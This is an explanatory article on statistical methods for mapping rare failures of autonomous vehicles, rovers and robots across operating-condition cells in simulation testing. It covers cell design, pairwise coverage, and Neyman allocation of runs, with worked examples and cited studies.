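# Mapping rare failures by operating condition in simulation tests of autonomous systems

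## Why an average failure rate can hide a local failure

An autonomous system is a vehicle, aircraft or robot that steers itself using sensor data, with little or no human control. Before releasing one, developers want to know how often it will fail. Counting failures on real roads takes far too long. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is even 20% safer than an average human driver. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual vehicle in a virtual world. By 2021, the robotaxi company Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

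The usual summary of a simulation test is an average failure rate, which is failures divided by trials or by distance. A system can have a low average and still fail often in one narrow combination of conditions, because failures in a combination that makes up a small part of the test add little to the average.

### Runs and failures

A run is one simulated trial with a definite start, end and outcome. Before it begins, the tester fixes some things, such as the map, and picks values for others, such as road friction, the sun's angle or another car's speed. The run then proceeds as a loop, which Zhong and colleagues describe. The simulator computes what the vehicle's sensors would pick up, such as the front camera's image. The driving software returns steering and braking commands. The simulator then moves the vehicle and everything around it forward by one time step, and the loop repeats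 until the run ends.

A failure is the event that the tester counts. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats it as any violation of a safety property that the tester has written down. One example is that two aircraft must never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Other testers count crashes, deaths, near-misses or moments when a human takes over. Near-misses are much more common than deaths, so the choice of event can greatly change the failure rate, and the tester has to choose before seeing any results.

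Defining a failure can require detailed rules. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes of Tesla cars with the driver-assistance system FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers a crash if it happened in reduced visibility and FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash also counts if the Tesla touched nothing but contributed to another vehicle's collision. An off-road test requires similar decisions, such as whether a vehicle that gets stuck in mud and stops safely has failed.

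Once testers have defined what counts as a failure, the failure rate is the probability that a run fails. Some testers instead report failures per kilometre or per hour.

### Conditions, cells and failure regions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. For a delivery robot, it might be dry pavements in daylight. An operating condition is one measurable or classifiable feature of the situation, such as terrain, lighting or speed.

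An ODD sets the limits of use but does not specify how often each condition arises within them. The operational profile, which is the probability distribution of operating conditions in actual use, provides that information. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates why it matters with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly and the classifier is the same throughout, so the results differ only because the mix of animals does. An average rate therefore means little unless the mix of conditions is reported with it.

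To find failures that the average hides, a tester can divide the ODD into cells. Each cell is one combination of ranges or categories of the chosen operating conditions, for example gravel, low sun and 20 to 30 km/h. Cells do not overlap, and together they cover the ODD. Choosing their boundaries is a separate problem. The cell weight is the share of actual use that falls in a cell. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the term *cell* in much the same way, though the term is not universal, and sets a minimum number of tests per cell.

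Cells are combinations of conditions because single conditions are often harmless on their own. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure of how thoroughly a set of driving simulations covers the possibilities. The measure counts pairs of categories as well as single ones because driving failures often come from context and behaviour together.

A failure region is the set of conditions in which a particular fault causes failures. It depends on the system, whereas the tester chooses the cell boundaries. The idea comes from ordinary software testing. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) cites several independent findings that the inputs on which a program fails tend to cluster. The clusters can be compact blocks, narrow strips or scattered points, and earlier researchers judged blocks and strips to be more common. Dividing the ODD into cells is useful only because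 failures cluster. If they were spread evenly, every cell would have roughly the average failure rate. However, a strip can run diagonally through several cells without filling any of them.

That evidence concerns computer programs with numeric inputs, which are simpler than a vehicle on a road, but field failures of driving systems also seem to cluster. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles with the system. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD missed the loss of visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects, separately for clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Calculating a crash rate in glare would require the distance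 driven in glare as well as the number of crashes. The agency also suspects that some crashes went unreported.

Waymo had a similar problem in June 2026, when it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis. Several had driven into closed construction zones on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo continued service on ordinary streets.

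### The Bernoulli model and the cost of rare failures

Turning counts into rates takes a model of chance, and the standard one is the Bernoulli model. Every run either fails or passes, every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and the outcome of one run has no influence on another. It is a coin toss with a very lopsided coin. In *n* runs the tester should expect *np* failures on average, and the probability of exactly *k* failures is

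C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* failures among *n* runs. The probability of no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This holds even if the driving software is deterministic, always failing in certain exact conditions and never in others. As long as the tester draws the conditions of each run independently from a fixed distribution, the outcomes still follow the model, and *p* is the chance of drawing conditions that cause a failure. This chance is the overall failure rate if the tester draws from the operational profile, or the failure rate of one cell if the tester draws only from within that cell.

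The model's assumptions can fail. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a software update or a changing environment alters *p* partway through testing, though they regard the model as a useful approximation. In a deterministic simulator, repeating a run from an identical start also produces an identical result, so 200 such repeats provide no more information than one run.

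Rare failures take many simulation runs to measure. If one run in a thousand fails, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the failure rate with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 failures, and so about 100,000 runs. At one minute each, those runs would keep one computer busy for 69 days. If failures are ten times rarer, all these run counts grow about tenfold. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) names this problem, in which most of the data contain hardly any information about the events of interest.

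### An example with 100 cells

In an invented example, a company tests a simulated off-road vehicle over 5 terrains, 4 bands of sun elevation and 5 speed bands, each 10 km/h wide, which makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 cells. The true failure rate is 0.1% in 99 of the cells and 5%, fifty times as high, in the remaining one (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h). That cell accounts for 0.5% of use, and the other 99 share the rest equally.

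The true overall rate is then

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 5% = 0.0995% + 0.025% = 0.1245%

which is barely above 0.1%. Nor would a large test of the average give the problem away. In 20,000 runs drawn from the operational profile, the tester should expect about 25 failures, against 20 if the bad cell were as good as the rest. Counts of this size vary by about five either way through luck alone, so the excess would pass for noise.

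The bad cell accounts for half a percent of use but a fifth of all failures. A quarry that works on gravel, soon after sunrise, at 25 km/h would have a failure about once in 20 runs, even though the overall rate is one in 800.

Sorting by one condition at a time helps only partly. If every cell gets the same number of runs, the expected failure rate on gravel is 0.345%, since the bad cell is one of twenty gravel cells. That is high enough to draw attention to gravel, but the rate in the bad cell is more than fourteen times as high, and the gravel average does not show which sun and speed conditions are involved.

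Even the 5% is an average. Every run in the bad cell may have a 5% chance of ending in a rollover, or a failure region may cover 5% of the cell, for example the part with the sun directly ahead at 28 to 30 km/h, and every run inside it fails. Wiesbrock recommends that testers keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be equal throughout each class, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources.

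Now suppose that the company makes 200 runs in each cell, 20,000 in all, with these results:

| Failures in 200 runs | Number of cells | Observed failure rate | Failures in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 (the bad cell) | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5% | 16 |
| 0 | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| All cells | 100 | 0.165% | 33 |

The tester does not know the true rates, and the table is a poor guide to most of them. Ninety-nine cells have a true rate of 0.1%, but 200 runs cannot produce a measured rate between 0% and 0.5%. The cell with 3 failures has a measured rate of 1.5%, fifteen times its true rate. The overall measured rate is also too high, at 33 failures in 20,000 runs, or 0.165%, compared with a true rate of 0.1245%. Part of this difference is luck, and the rest comes from splitting the runs equally among the cells, which gave the bad cell 1% of the runs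 when it has only 0.5% of the use.

The table leaves several questions open. Terrain, sun and speed may have been the wrong conditions to divide by, and 200 runs in every cell may have been an inefficient use of the 20,000 runs. The eighty cells without a failure could still have failure rates above zero, and the tester has to estimate how high those rates could be. The cell with 3 failures might be a second weak spot or might be chance. The fault behind the 10 failures might extend into neighbouring cells, or it might lie in the simulated gravel rather than the vehicle. The company also still needs an overall failure rate that it can defend.

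### Finding, locating and estimating

Testers run simulations to find a failure, to locate where failures concentrate, or to estimate the overall failure rate. A test that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

Finding a failure, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, takes only one bad run, however the tester finds it. Random search is slow when failures are rare, so testers steer the search with a score, such as the closest distance between the vehicle and an obstacle, and keep adjusting the conditions to make the score worse. They can also look for the most likely failure. However, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), these searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In the example, a search might return forty rollovers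 from one ordinary cell on sand, since even cells with a failure rate of 0.1% contain failures. That count would reflect how long the search continued, not how often the vehicle rolls over in that cell.

A long list of failures does not show that repairs will make much difference. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many of these bugs makes almost no difference to users.

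To locate a weakness, the tester has to know how many runs each cell received, including cells with no failures. Rarely used cells also need enough runs to show a problem. The equal split does reasonably well here because it puts 200 runs in the bad cell, while drawing from the operational profile would have put about 100 there.

To estimate the overall rate, the tester instead needs to distribute runs in proportion to actual use or correct the results by cell weight afterwards. Zhao and colleagues connect this with an old distinction in software engineering between debug testing, which looks for defects and usually ignores the operational profile, and acceptance testing, which depends on that profile.

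*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that one method can find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the probability of failure, because a method that estimates this probability by mapping where failures lie finds failures along the way. This seems right for methods that build such a map, but not for a bare average, which yields a rate and some failures without showing where failures lie. A tester who wants one set of runs to serve more than one aim should at least record the exact conditions of every run and the probability with which the test plan selected them. Analysts need the conditions to sort the failures into cells later, and the probabilities to correct for testing some cells more heavily than others.

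## Choosing the operating conditions and drawing the cells

The invented company divided its ODD by terrain, sun elevation and speed without having to defend the choice. A real tester starts from a far longer list. ISO 34503 (2023), the international standard for describing the ODD of an automated road vehicle, groups attributes under scenery (road types, junctions), environmental conditions (weather, light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Wiesbrock, who works on automated trains, goes further and divides a railway line into pieces of track, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. With lists like these, a tester is less likely to overlook fog or level crossings, but can divide the ODD by only a few of the attributes, because each added condition multiplies the number of cells.

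### Which conditions to divide by

A condition is worth dividing by if it could plausibly cause failures, if testers can measure it both in the simulator and in the field, and if they can set its value before the run.

The share of ground covered by rocks is a good example. Analysts can estimate it from orbital images of Mars, and a simulator can scatter rocks at any density. It also has a clear causal link to failure, because the software of NASA's Curiosity rover treats the rover as a disk wide enough to contain it at any heading, which rules out gaps that it could pass through if it lined up correctly. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) reports that this simplification hampers navigation where rocks cover more than 7% of the ground. At 15%, the chance of finding a 100-metre route is close to zero.

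The same condition can affect one system much more than another. In *Multifractal Terrain Generation for Evaluating Autonomous Off-Road Ground Vehicles* (2025), a simulated vehicle attempted 20 straight paths on each of 20 maps at every level of roughness. Its median success rate fell by 22.5% over one step in roughness and by 25% over the next. Majhor and Bos (2025), in *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*, tested a vehicle that plans its own route. Over 30,000 simulated trials, the mission (a start and a goal) and the planner's settings affected the results more than roughness did. The planner can steer around rough ground, so success presumably depends on whether there is a way around it between the start and the goal.

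The mission is still a poor condition to divide by, because the vehicle will face new missions in use. A better condition would be a measurable feature that missions with many failures share, such as the steepest slope on the easiest available route. The planner's settings do not belong among the operating conditions, because a map of failures should describe one system with fixed settings. Majhor and Bos tried 20 combinations of seven settings, which amounts to testing 20 systems, and their overall success rate of 98% is an average over all of them.

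Measuring conditions in the field can be expensive when people have to watch the recordings. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) train a small model to label driving scenes using features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed. Their labels come from a list of 95 kinds of traffic conflict, drawn up for a study of human drivers. The small model learns from a larger one, so it can inherit the larger model's mistakes. Many of the labels are also hard to use as cells because they describe what the vehicle did, such as running off the right side of the road, which a tester can't know before the run.

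### Speed and other things that the system controls

Speed needs more care than rock cover because the vehicle changes it during the run. Take the bad cell from the example (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h), where 10 of 200 runs failed. Suppose that in six of those runs the vehicle had braked to below 20 km/h by the time it rolled over. If the tester sorts failures by the speed at failure, those six move to the next band down. The bad cell then has 4 failures in 200 runs, a rate of 2% instead of 5%, and the slower cell gains six failures from runs that didn't start there. Both rates are wrong because a run that passes has no speed at failure, so the tester has sorted the passes by one speed and the failures by another.

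Sorting every run by its average speed would at least be consistent, but it could make slow driving look dangerous. If a vehicle slows down whenever the sun dazzles its camera, its hardest moments will fall in the low-speed cells.

The simplest solution is to sort runs by commanded speed and log the actual speed for later investigation of failures. If the vehicle chooses its own speed, the tester can instead sort runs by something the vehicle doesn't control, such as the speed limit or the speed of surrounding traffic.

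Simulators that generate their scenes with a neural network have a related problem, because they do not always produce the conditions the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might yield a daytime scene with only vehicles. *WM-Cov* therefore keeps separate counts of the conditions requested, the conditions that occurred, and the conditions supported by plausible, non-duplicate runs. In its main experiment, 304 of 360 requests led to complete runs of the requested kind and 56 led only to partial ones. If the requested rain never appeared, a tester can reasonably move the run to the dry cell, but should decide this from the opening scene and apply the same rule to passes and failures.

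### Where to put the boundaries

Some cell boundaries follow from physics or the system's design. The planner that Majhor and Bos tested rejects any spot where the vehicle would roll by more than about 30 degrees, so side slopes just below and just above that angle pose different problems.

Such thresholds move when the system changes. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) compares a variant of the older Mars rovers' obstacle check with a new one, called ACE, for NASA's Perseverance rover. ACE calculates the worst-case clearance under the rover's body, which allows the rover to straddle small rocks. In simulation, the rover had to reach a goal 20 metres away on flat ground, with 20 terrains at each of four rock densities. With the old check, it reached the goal on 40% of the terrains at 10% rock cover and on none at 15% or 20%. With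 ACE, it succeeded at least 95% of the time up to 15% cover, but much less often at 20%. An ideal planner, too slow for a real rover, reached the goal on every terrain, so the failures were not caused by impassable terrain. A tester would therefore want a boundary near 10% for the old check and one between 15% and 20% for ACE.

Without a threshold, the tester can make the bands equally wide or give them equal shares of actual use. Suppose the sun at a quarry is between 0 and 60 degrees high during working hours, and below 10 degrees for only 8% of that time. With four equal shares, each band would contain 25% of the working time, so the lowest would extend well above 10 degrees and mix dazzling light with harmless light. Four bands of 15 degrees might separate the two better, though the lowest would cover little of the working time. Equal shares have an advantage when the aim is to estimate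 an overall failure rate, because the same number of runs in every cell then matches actual use if the conditions vary independently.

Testing only the midpoint of a band leaves the rest of its range untested. *Design and Experimental Validation of the Separation and Deployment System* (2026) reports tests at nine slopes, from −45 to +45 degrees, of a device that releases small lunar rovers. It notes that success need not change smoothly with slope, since a rover may recover at one angle but not at the next, depending partly on which part touches the ground first. Wiesbrock avoids testing only midpoints by drawing exact values at random from each range.

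Some combinations of ranges cannot occur, such as a high sun at midnight, and the tester should remove these before counting cells but keep combinations that are merely rare. Impossible combinations can make up most of the grid. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided its starting positions by two angles and the depth of insertion, which gave 119 × 119 × 7 = 99,127 cells. Only 5,075 remained after they excluded positions that the robot could not reach or that the task did not allow. They warn that a mistake in the exclusion rules can also remove positions that matter.

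### Boundaries drawn after the failures

Drawing cell boundaries around failures after seeing them can make a chance cluster look like a pattern. Suppose a tester spreads runs evenly over speeds from 0 to 50 km/h and gets five failures that have nothing to do with speed. A band chosen beforehand, say 20 to 30 km/h, has a 5.8% probability of containing at least three of them. If the tester instead places a 10 km/h band wherever it contains the most failures, the probability is 58%.

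A statistical test that takes the band as given would therefore understate the role of luck by a factor of ten. A tester can calculate the correct figure here because there is only one condition and one band width. A tester who has also tried other widths, merged two terrains and moved the sun boundary no longer knows how many different maps the same data could have produced.

The remedy is easy in simulation, where the tester can use the old failures to draw new boundaries and then judge the new cells only on fresh runs.

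### Whether a cell can be uniform

In an ideal cell, every run has the same chance of failing. An earlier version of this idea in ordinary software testing is the uniformity hypothesis, under which testers divide the inputs into classes until any two from the same class are equally good at exposing a given error. Wiesbrock adapts it in his September 2026 report on probabilistically extended ontologies, which are structured descriptions of an ODD with probabilities attached. He advises testers to keep dividing until failure rates are equal within each class, or to make the model as fine as possible where that is impractical. This raises the question of whether a tester could recognise a uniform cell.

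A cell is strictly uniform if every exact set of conditions in it has the same failure probability. In a deterministic system, that probability is always 0 or 1 because the same conditions always give the same outcome, so the runs in a strictly uniform cell must all pass or all fail. It makes more sense to require only that every sizeable part of the cell has the same failure rate. The tester can check this by cutting the cell in two and comparing the halves.

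In the bad cell, a cut at 25 km/h might leave 100 runs on each side. If the failure rate is the same on both sides, the cell's 10 failures will split 9 to 1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time, and 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 10% of the time. So even a fourfold difference in the true rates, 8% against 2%, would typically produce an 8-to-2 split, and the tester could not rule out chance.

The other cells are much harder to check. Eighty of them had no failures, which leaves nothing to compare. Suppose an ordinary cell with an average failure rate of 0.1% consists of one half at 0.15% and another at 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would need about 31,000 runs in that cell, but the whole test had only 20,000. The result would also apply to only one way of splitting the cell, and splitting it by the direction of the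 sun might give a different result.

A tester can therefore sometimes show that a cell is not uniform, but can never show that it is.

Dividing as finely as possible, as Wiesbrock advises, can also make a weakness harder to locate. Halving the bad cell along all three conditions would make eight cells of 25 runs each. With a failure rate of 5%, each cell would contain 1.25 failures on average, too few to stand out.

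### Ten million cells or 1,125 pairs

Ten conditions with five levels each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. At 200 runs per cell and one minute per run, one computer would need about 3,700 years.

Pairwise coverage, a common compromise, requires every combination of two levels from two different conditions to appear in at least one run. Ten conditions with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. A single run covers 45 of these, so at least 25 runs are needed. The actual number is somewhat higher, but a few dozen runs are enough.

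However, some failures, like the one in the example, need three conditions at once. There, 25 runs can cover every pair of terrain, sun and speed conditions. The tester makes one run for each terrain at each speed and distributes the four sun bands so that each occurs with every terrain and every speed. Only one of these runs is on gravel at 20 to 30 km/h, and it has about a one in four chance of being under a low sun. In that cell, the vehicle fails once in 20 runs. Complete pairwise coverage would therefore expose the weakness about one time in 80.

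Testing every combination of three levels would guarantee at least one run in the bad cell. With ten conditions, covering all 15,000 combinations would take at least 125 runs, and a single run in the bad cell would still find the failure only 5% of the time.

Wiesbrock has a different objection, that combinatorial methods ignore how common each case is. In his example of cats and dogs, they select long-snouted and short-snouted cats in roughly equal numbers, whatever the proportions in the population. This is a good reason to correct any overall failure rate estimated from pairwise tests, but it is no reason to avoid those tests when choosing the first few dozen runs of a search for failures.

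WM-Cov combines single and pairwise coverage in one score:

coverage = *α* · Σ *w*ᵈ · Covᵈ + (1 − *α*) · Cov(pairs)

Here Covᵈ is the share of categories of feature *d* that the runs have reached, *w*ᵈ is the weight of that feature, and *α* sets the balance between single categories and pairs. If *α* is one half, a test that reaches every single category but only half of the pairs scores 75%, which overstates its coverage of pairs. The features also include how risky a run became and how it failed, so finding a new type of failure raises the score. This is useful for deciding when to stop testing, but it means that a score of 75% does not show that the runs covered 75% of the ODD. WM-Cov also reports the numbers of valid failures and simulator artefacts alongside its coverage figures.

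### Covered cells and missed failures

A tester usually counts a cell as covered after one run, whatever the result. If the cell's failure rate is 5%, that run has a 95% chance of passing.

Tests of the surgical robot show that covering every cell can still miss a lot. Jiang and colleagues sorted the robot's failures into seven patterns by the needle's path. In one, the needle leaves the eye safely through the permitted channel and then enters forbidden tissue from outside. They compared a systematic test of one run per cell with random runs and a genetic search, which repeatedly alters the starting positions that look most likely to fail.

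| Method | Runs | Share of cells visited | Failures | Patterns found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run in every cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 of 7 |
| Random | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 of 7 |
| Genetic search | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 of 7 |

The random and genetic methods each ran in four batches of 4,603, and the shares of cells visited are averages per batch.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the systematic test, which had just over a quarter as many runs. The four patterns it missed account for only 10 of the 18,412 random runs, so a random test of 5,075 runs would have found about three such failures. Missing them all could be partly bad luck. Jiang and colleagues attribute the misses to different behaviour within the same cell, which is also plausible, since the result from one starting position is weak evidence about others nearby. Whatever the cause, the systematic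 test missed these rare failures despite its full coverage.

The genetic search has the opposite weakness. It found every pattern but left 88% of the cells untested in an average batch. Its 89% failure rate depends on which conditions the search tested, so the rate doesn't measure how often the robot fails.

### NASA's rover trials

NASA tested Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, over simulated terrains of varying slope and rock cover. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator, which models how the rover settles and slips on the ground and can run many trials in parallel.

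Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, used it to test new ways of ranking the rover's possible paths. In each trial, the rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. It failed if it found no feasible path, broke a safety limit or ran out of time. They report results separately for benign terrain, which has at most 7% rock cover and a slope of at most 15 degrees, and complex terrain, which is steeper or rockier. *MLNav* (2022) reports the same experiments and adds another version of the planner. It gives a total of 1,500 terrains, and Abcouwer and colleagues count 780 trials on complex terrain.

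| Version of the planner | Success on benign terrain | Success on complex terrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ENav | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| With a learned ranking of paths | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| Learned ranking, more candidate paths | 99.9% | 73.9% |
| Learned ranking, paths planned further ahead | 98.5% | 59.9% |
| Learned ranking, path segments of mixed length | 99.7% | 78.8% |

Even this coarse division of the terrains was worthwhile. The five versions differ by at most 1.5 percentage points on benign terrain but by almost 19 on complex terrain, where planning further ahead is, surprisingly, the worst option. In every failed trial, the rover did not arrive; none failed because the rover broke a safety limit.

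The figure of 69.9% is still an average over very different terrains. The ACE tests suggest that 15% and 20% rock cover should not share a cell, and the complex group also contains steep slopes. Abcouwer and colleagues gave less weight to terrains that are less likely on Mars, so the figure can differ from both the plain share of successful trials and the success rate for a particular slope and rock density. They calculated the margin of error, about three percentage points, as if all 780 trials counted equally, so the true margin is probably larger.

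*Machine Learning based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Ono, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) includes a 2018 poster about storing useful paths to save computing time. This earlier study used a proper grid, crossing four rock densities (7%, 10%, 12% and 15%) with five slopes (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees). It simulated 50 scenarios for each of the 20 combinations at each of four limits on the number of stored paths, or 4,000 in total. The overall result was about 2% worse than the original planner's on the project's own measure, but the poster doesn't give a success rate for each combination.

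The more recent trials by Majhor and Bos are much larger, at 30,000 runs, but they cover only three terrains, so the 2018 design remains closer to a map of failures by condition. Its 50 scenarios per combination would be enough to notice a success rate of 70%, but if one run in a thousand failed, about 95% of the combinations would show no failures.

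## Deciding how many simulation runs each cell gets

After drawing the cells, the tester has to divide a limited number of runs among them. The invented company gave each of its 100 cells 200 runs and found 10 failures in the bad cell (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h). The table compares four ways to divide the same 20,000 runs, using the true failure rates of 5% in the bad cell and 0.1% in each of the other 99.

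| Plan | Runs in the bad cell | Runs in each ordinary cell | Expected failures in the bad cell | Variance of the overall rate, against random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By operational profile | 100 | 201 | 5 | 1% lower |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10% lower |
| Neyman | 670 | 195 | 33 | 15% lower |
| Pilot, then more runs where failures occurred | usually 980 | 150 in most | 49 | 9% higher |

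The variance is the average squared error of the estimated overall failure rate. Random sampling means drawing all 20,000 runs from the operational profile without regard to cells, so the bad cell gets about 100 of them by chance.

The plans differ much more in how clearly they expose the bad cell. With 100 runs there, the tester has a 26% chance of seeing three failures or fewer, which is no more than the highest count in any ordinary cell in the company's test. With 200 runs the chance is 1%, and with 670 it is practically zero. Neyman allocation achieves this by giving each ordinary cell only about six fewer runs than the operational profile does.

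### The Neyman rule

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule for dividing a sample among groups so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. The estimate is the sum of the observed failure rates, each multiplied by its cell weight *w*ₕ. A single run in cell *h* has a standard deviation (a measure of how much outcomes vary) of σₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the cell's failure rate. Averaging over *n*ₕ runs divides the variance by *n*ₕ, so the variance of the overall estimate is

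*V* = Σ *w*ₕ²σₕ² / *n*ₕ

Adding one run to a cell reduces its term in this sum by about *w*ₕ²σₕ²/*n*ₕ². If that saving is larger in one cell than in another, moving a run between them makes the estimate more precise. At the best allocation no such move can help, so the saving is the same everywhere. That means *w*ₕσₕ/*n*ₕ is the same everywhere too, and with *n* runs in total

*n*ₕ = *n* · *w*ₕσₕ / Σ *w*σ

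No other allocation of the same *n* runs gives a lower variance than the Neyman rule. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), which applies the rule to a problem in quantum computing, derives the minimum from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the notation used here, the inequality is (Σ *w*σ)² ≤ (Σ *w*²σ²/*n*ₕ) · (Σ *n*ₕ) = *V* · *n*. The variance is therefore at least (Σ *w*σ)²/*n*, and only the Neyman rule reaches that value.

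In the example, σ is 0.218 in the bad cell and 0.0316 in an ordinary one. Multiplying by the cell weights of 0.5% and about 1% gives 0.00109 and 0.00032, so the bad cell should get 3.4 times as many runs as an ordinary cell. For rare failures σ is close to √*p*, so a cell with fifty times the failure rate should get only about seven times as many runs per unit of weight.

The formula rarely gives a whole number of runs for each cell. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) warns that rounding and then adjusting the total by hand can miss the best allocation. It points to an exact method, which is also used to allocate seats in the US Congress. The difference is negligible with about 195 runs per cell, but it could matter with three or four.

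### Small gains for the overall rate

Jain, Shashaani and Byon (2024), in *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling*, give the variances for both proportional and Neyman allocation. Multiplied by the number of runs, they can be set beside the variance of random sampling:

- random sampling: *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.001243, where *p* is the overall failure rate
- proportional to cell weight: Σ *w*σ² = 0.001232
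- Neyman: (Σ *w*σ)² = 0.001059

With 20,000 runs, Neyman allocation reduces the typical error in estimating the overall failure rate of 0.1245% to 0.0230 percentage points, from 0.0249 with random sampling. The company could get the same improvement by adding about 3,500 runs to the random sample.

Proportional allocation removes only the variance that comes from differences between cells, Σ *w*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)². The bad cell's failure rate is far from the average, but its weight is so small that the sum is only 0.000012. Nearly all the variance comes from whether an individual run within a cell fails, and dividing the ODD does not reduce it.

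The gain can be far larger in other problems. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025) describes stratified sampling, the general name for sampling cell by cell, as an efficient way to estimate small failure probabilities. If the company knew that the system could never fail in the 99 ordinary cells, Neyman allocation would put every run in the bad cell and reduce the variance by a factor of 210. In this example, however, the ordinary cells cause four fifths of all failures, so the company still has to test them.

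Precision also falls only slightly if the allocation is somewhat wrong. Jain and colleagues use a standard textbook formula in which a cell's contribution to the loss is the square of the gap between its actual and ideal number of runs, divided by the actual number. Giving the bad cell 200 runs instead of 670 raises the variance by less than 6%. But because the actual number is in the denominator, the loss is large when a cell gets far too few runs. With only 10 runs in the bad cell, the variance would more than triple.

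A company that only wants the overall failure rate has little reason to divide its simulation runs among cells. Dividing them lets the tester see where the failures are.

### A pilot with no failures

The Neyman rule requires σₕ, which depends on the failure rate that the tester is trying to measure. The tester therefore usually starts with a pilot, which uses a small share of the runs to estimate σₕ in each cell, and then divides the remaining runs by the rule. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* notes that the pilot runs can count towards the final estimate, but that the allocation then rests on noisy estimates of σₕ.

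When failures are rare, all the pilot runs in a cell may pass. The estimated σ is then zero, and the rule gives the cell no further runs. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), which is about experiments comparing two treatments, gives the probability that *M* yes-or-no outcomes are all the same as *p*ᴹ + (1 − *p*)ᴹ. With 50 pilot runs per cell, that probability is 8% for the bad cell and 95% for an ordinary one.

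Suppose the pilot goes fairly well, with two failures in the bad cell and one in each of five ordinary cells. The rule then divides the remaining 15,000 runs among these six cells. Each of the five ordinary cells gets about 2,600 runs, and the bad cell gets only 1,800 because its weight is half as large. The other 94 cells stay at 50 runs each and an observed failure rate of zero. The company would estimate an overall failure rate of about 0.03%, a quarter of the true rate.

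*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) avoids this by splitting the runs equally whenever a pilot standard deviation is zero. That is sensible for two treatments, but with 100 cells and rare failures, some cell will always have a zero, so the company would just get an equal split. Another fix is to add half a failure and half a pass to every cell's record before applying the rule. Every cell then gets some runs, but if the pilot found two or three failures in the bad cell, that cell gets only 210 to 245 runs in total rather than the ideal 670, which a pilot of this size is too small to justify.

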